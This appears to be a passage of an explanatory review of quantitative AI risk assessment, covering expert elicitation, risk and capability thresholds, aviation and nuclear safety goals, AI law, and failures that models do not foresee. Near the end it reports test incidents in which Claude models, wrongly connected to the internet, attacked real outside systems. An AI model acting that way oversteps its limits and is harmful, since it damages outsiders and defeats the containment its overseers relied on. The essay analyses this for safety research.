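SaferAI's main reply is that experts can answer narrow questions better than broad ones. A commenter disputed this in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. The commenter would show experts an AI system and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year, so that they could allow for effects the formula leaves out. For example, if attacks became very profitable, more criminals would attempt them and companies would spend more on defense. The commenter also argued that if experts agree on the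 narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about the model itself, and multiplying their answers hides this disagreement.

SaferAI answered that experts faced with a broad question often have different scenarios in mind, so it is hard to tell what they disagree about. It cited three older studies that supported breaking questions down. But it conceded that the benefit might be lost when the answers are combined, and said it would like to compare both methods. That seems the right test. Until someone runs it, there is a stronger case for breaking questions down to find which stage of an attack matters most than to estimate the total.

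Correlation between steps is one way to lose the benefit. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each is equally likely to have a 0.4 or a 0.8 chance of success, depending on how much AI helps. The average for each step is 0.6. If the steps vary independently, the average chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. But the same AI skills may help with every step, so that all five chances are high or all five are low. The average is then (0.4⁵ + 0.8⁵) ÷ 2, or 0.169. With 200 attempts and $2 million in damage per success, the expected damage is about $68 million instead of $31 million. Raising the chance of success at every step from 0.6 to 0.7, with no correlation, would increase the expected damage by about as much.

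SaferAI's models account for some of the dependence between their inputs. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the one before it succeeded, and every run of the simulation takes all its inputs from a single expert, so if that expert expects a lot of uplift at every step, the whole run reflects it. But the models do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. Adding the missing links would require still more estimates. As Jackson and colleagues point out, even ten inputs form 45 pairs, and experts would have to judge how strongly each pair is correlated. Poor estimates of these correlations could easily make a model worse.

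### Ranges and checks against the world

Another reply is that the experts give ranges and practice estimating first. SaferAI gave them exercises in calibration. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70 percent likely, about 70 percent happen. Superforecasters also questioned the experts about their reasoning. Some experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as one would hope, but others barely widened theirs. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure without AI, which the expert seems to have overlooked.

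Ranges are still better than single numbers, because they show readers how little the experts know. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges cover uncertainty about average damage, not the full spread of possible attacks. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the harm, the models will probably underestimate it, so Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such extremes separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for one type of attack, worms that destroy data as they spread, like WannaCry and NotPetya.

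The best answer to the objection would be a record of correct predictions. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage does not change, someone should review the model. One of their ransomware models predicts that gangs will launch many more attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because criminals, defenders and AI systems all change at the same time.

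Experiments avoid that problem. Researchers can give an AI system to some volunteers but not others, and compare the results with predictions published in advance. Murray and colleagues hope to take part in such studies, and Jackson and colleagues recommend using them to test models piece by piece. These experiments can show whether AI helps a novice break into a network, but not how many gangs will form or how much their victims will lose. Estimates of catastrophic risk may never be fully tested, since they are meant to help prevent the events that would confirm them. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which defense would reduce it most, and a company could use that result to decide how to spend its security budget.

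## Numerical limits on AI risk and the problem of unforeseen failures

A company can choose between two defenses without deciding how much risk is too much, but it has to decide that before it can judge whether an AI system is safe enough to release. One way is to set a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size, above which a system may not be developed or used. Aircraft and nuclear reactor regulators have used such numbers for decades.

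### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, defines a failure as "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure that would kill or seriously injure only a few people may be a hundred times more likely.

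The limit applies to each catastrophic failure separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it is based on the assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so the implied limit on their total risk is one in 10 million per flight hour. If an aircraft had 1,000, each could meet the limit while the total risk was ten times higher than intended. An AI limit that applied to each scenario would have the same weakness, and nobody knows how many catastrophic scenarios an AI system has.

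In addition to its numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. It counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, which is a strict safeguard against common-cause failure. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable. Its definition of outside events excludes sabotage, but many of the worst AI scenarios begin with someone who wants to cause harm.

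Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) safety goals, an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, reactor accidents should kill no more than 5 in 10 million. A similar goal covers cancer deaths.

Estimating deaths is difficult, so designers often use simpler goals for the reactor itself. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives these as less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000. Rasmussen's 1975 estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would have met the core-damage goal by a factor of two. The NRC has insisted that its safety goals are goals, not limits. They influence its decisions about new requirements,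 but a plant does not automatically have to close for missing one.

### What AI developers use instead

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, whatever the estimated probability of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the hacking thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, included systems that could carry out complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Google's threshold was "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at a severe scale.

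Jackson and colleagues object that companies rarely define words like "reasonably" and "sufficient", and often fail to say whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Some companies have tried numerical thresholds. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, based its threshold partly on a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find an unknown software flaw. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested treating an AI system as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity at important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped that figure. Both thresholds measure how much an AI system helps, not the probability that anyone will come to harm.

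A company can test today whether its system crosses a capability threshold, which is a great practical advantage. But the same capability can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. An AI system that finds software flaws may do little harm if only the software's owners can use it, but a great deal if anyone can.

### The case for limiting the risk itself

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons for setting limits on risk directly. Such limits apply to harm, which is what people care about. They can use the same units for different dangers, so a company can compare a cyber attack with a biological one, and a regulator can compare AI with aviation. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. And if regulators set the limit,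 they can let companies find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

A regulator can enforce a limit by refusing permission when an estimate is above it, but this gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps with acquiring the organism and another how much it helps with releasing it. Assessors who cannot see each other's estimates find it harder to aim for a convenient total.

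Someone also has to choose the number. Koessler and colleagues report that the annual probability regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A regulator copying another industry's limit could therefore arrive at very different limits depending on which industry it copied. British nuclear regulators use two numbers instead of one. They treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, a common rule in British safety law requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

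For dangers that already exist, such as cyber attacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the risk that AI adds, so the choice of baseline also matters. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and each new AI system is compared with the one before it. Ten systems in a row could each add 0.9 points and pass, and together they would add nine points. Comparing every system with a fixed baseline without AI would prevent this, though that baseline will become harder to estimate as AI spreads.

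Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable a basis for deciding whether a company may release a system. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. To set a capability threshold, a company chooses a risk threshold, models the pathways to harm, and then looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold.

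In an invented example, a regulator allows AI to add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. A risk model estimates that two groups attempt such an attack each year and that AI with a certain test score raises each group's chance of success by 0.0002. The added risk is about 4 in 10,000, so before its AI reaches that score, the company must add safeguards that remove at least three quarters of the added risk. The safeguards would have to remove 97.5 percent if the true increase were ten times larger than estimated, while no extra safeguards would be needed if it were ten times smaller.

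With errors this large, it makes sense to treat the threshold as one consideration among several. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose estimate exceeds the threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of stopping automatically. But a company that is free to overrule the threshold can again persuade itself to accept the risk. Notifying a regulator with the power to say no would prevent this better than notifying the company's own board.

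*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is mainly about who should choose the numerical limit on AI risk. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and others should decide which are acceptable. AI developers now do both. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers use the idea of an arms race with China to justify looser standards, especially for military AI, and that armed forces may end up with systems that would fail ordinary safety engineering standards.

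Khlaaf and Myers West argue more convincingly about who should set the thresholds than about how loose they are. Most developers' thresholds contain no probability, so nobody can tell whether they permit more risk than the limits for reactors or airliners do. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many of the abilities that developers worry about as speculative, a view that has become hard to defend for hacking. According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

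### Judging whether a system has crossed the line

Once a limit is set, someone has to combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion to judge whether an AI system exceeds it. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Given new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of all the others.

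Suppose a regulator wants no more than a 15 percent chance that AI-written scam emails will cause $1 billion in extra losses next year. Experts estimate a 20 percent chance that a new AI system writes at an expert level. They put the chance of such losses at 30 percent if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent, which is below the limit.

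Testers then run a trial that an expert-level system would pass 90 percent of the time and a weaker one 20 percent of the time. The system passes, so the chance that it is expert-level rises to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.53. The chance of the losses rises to 0.53 × 0.3 + 0.47 × 0.05, or about 0.18, which puts the system over the limit.

A network can also handle the correlated steps that cause trouble in SaferAI's models, because one variable for the AI system's skill can affect every stage of an attack. But it needs many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are hard to apply when attackers and defenders respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing and do not propose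 a definitive limit. For now, the method is more useful for identifying which evidence would change a decision than for making the decision.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California has set a maximum probability for catastrophic harm from AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose AI to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories must model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, though they may express the estimate in words instead of numbers. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Each company also sets its own levels of acceptable risk, which it must define in terms of model capabilities and may supplement with risk estimates.

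California's SB 53, also from 2025, does specify a size of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI system will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a system's capabilities could pose such a risk. "Material" suggests that a tiny probability does not count, but the law sets no cutoff, so one company could treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as material while another ignored it.

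The word "foreseeable" raises a different problem, because a company can hardly plan for a harm nobody has imagined, even though such a harm would kill just as many people.

### Why an incomplete list matters more for a limit

The completeness problem is much more serious when setting a numerical limit on risk than when choosing between two known defenses. Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop report that a model covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on total risk, but a regulator who wants to show that a system is safe needs an upper bound.

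Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the scenarios in the model add up to 6 in 100,000. The system seems to pass, but it fails if the missing scenarios add another 6 in 100,000. If the listed scenarios alone added up to 2 in 10,000, and the estimates were sound, the regulator could reject the system without worrying about what was missing. An incomplete model can therefore justify rejecting a system more easily than approving one. At Fukushima, the operator's very low estimate left out tsunamis, so it could not show that the plant was safe.

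Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) made a more general argument in *Probing the Improbable*, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. A calculated probability is only valid if the reasoning behind it is sound, and the theory, the model or the arithmetic might contain a mistake. The full risk has to include that possibility:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

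Suppose a company's risk model estimates a 1 in a million chance of disaster, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The full risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company improves its safeguards until the model's estimate falls to 1 in a billion, but the chance and consequences of a flaw stay the same, the full risk is still about 1 in 10,000.

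The argument's weak point is the 1 in 100 figure, because it is hard to say how dangerous an unknown flaw would make the system. If the figure were 1 in 100,000, the full risk would be only about 1.1 in a million, and the original estimate would have been nearly right. The argument therefore cannot establish the true risk, but it does give a good reason to distrust a very small number from a new kind of model, and all models of AI risk are new.

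### What the 2026 test incidents suggest

The assumption that a test is isolated from the internet can fail. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

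A fault tree would probably have included the misconfiguration, though this is an inference, not something Anthropic reported. Analysts have included mistakes by maintenance workers since the 1975 reactor study, and a wrongly configured network is a similar mistake. Under the heading "a test harms an outsider", they would have drawn an AND gate joining two causes, that the isolation fails and that the model attacks something real.

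They could easily have misjudged the second cause. Suppose they gave each cause a probability of 1 in 100 per test, for a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. A model might well refuse to attack a real company in ordinary use, but in these tests its task was to hack, and the testers had assured it that nothing was real. Once the isolation failed, an attack was far more likely than 1 in 100. If an attack was nearly certain then, the true risk was close to 1 in 100 per test, and a few hundred tests would probably have produced an incident.

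So the incidents are weak evidence that AI fails in ways nobody could foresee, but better evidence for Ord and colleagues' point, since a tree could have listed both causes and still given a probability that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Margins, revision and firm guarantees

Engineers have long dealt with the unforeseen by leaving a safety margin. The FAA lists margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions" among its principles of safe design. An AI company could likewise add safeguards well before its tests show a dangerous ability. A useful margin has to reduce harm even when the risk model is wrong, for example by limiting how many people can use a new system at first. A stricter numerical limit is not enough, because a lower estimate from a flawed model does not reduce the risk created by the flaw.

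Regular revision also helps. Assessors can add each newly discovered failure to the model, and they should learn from near misses like Anthropic's incidents. Revision works best when small failures come before large ones. But it is slow compared with AI development, and participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that risk modelers lack the resources to keep up.

Regulators can also avoid relying too heavily on the estimate. The FAA treats a favorable calculation as some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough, and Koessler and colleagues want AI risk estimates to play a similar role. This is sensible, but it leaves open what should stop a company when the estimate is favorable and there is little other evidence.

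Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose pairing probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine the two. For example, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. Similarly, the American rule for licensing new reactors sets a fixed radiation limit for a standard group of accidents and requires risk measures that the NRC accepts for other events, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the risk models, and regulators could compare the results with limits chosen in advance.

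The guarantee is hard to provide for a neural network. Engineers can show that a reactor meets a design rule because they designed its parts, but they did not design the parts of a neural network in this way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that can be proven safe. Even a proof would depend on its assumptions. For example, a proof that a test system cannot reach the internet would not hold if someone connected the system to the wrong network.

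A firm barrier can prevent harms that a long list of scenarios would miss. A test system with no physical connection to the internet cannot attack outsiders over it, even if nobody predicted that it would try. Analysts then have to list the ways the barrier could fail, which is a much shorter list than everything a capable AI system might do. But a company that sells AI agents to millions of people usually needs them to use the internet, and nobody can yet guarantee what the agents will do there.
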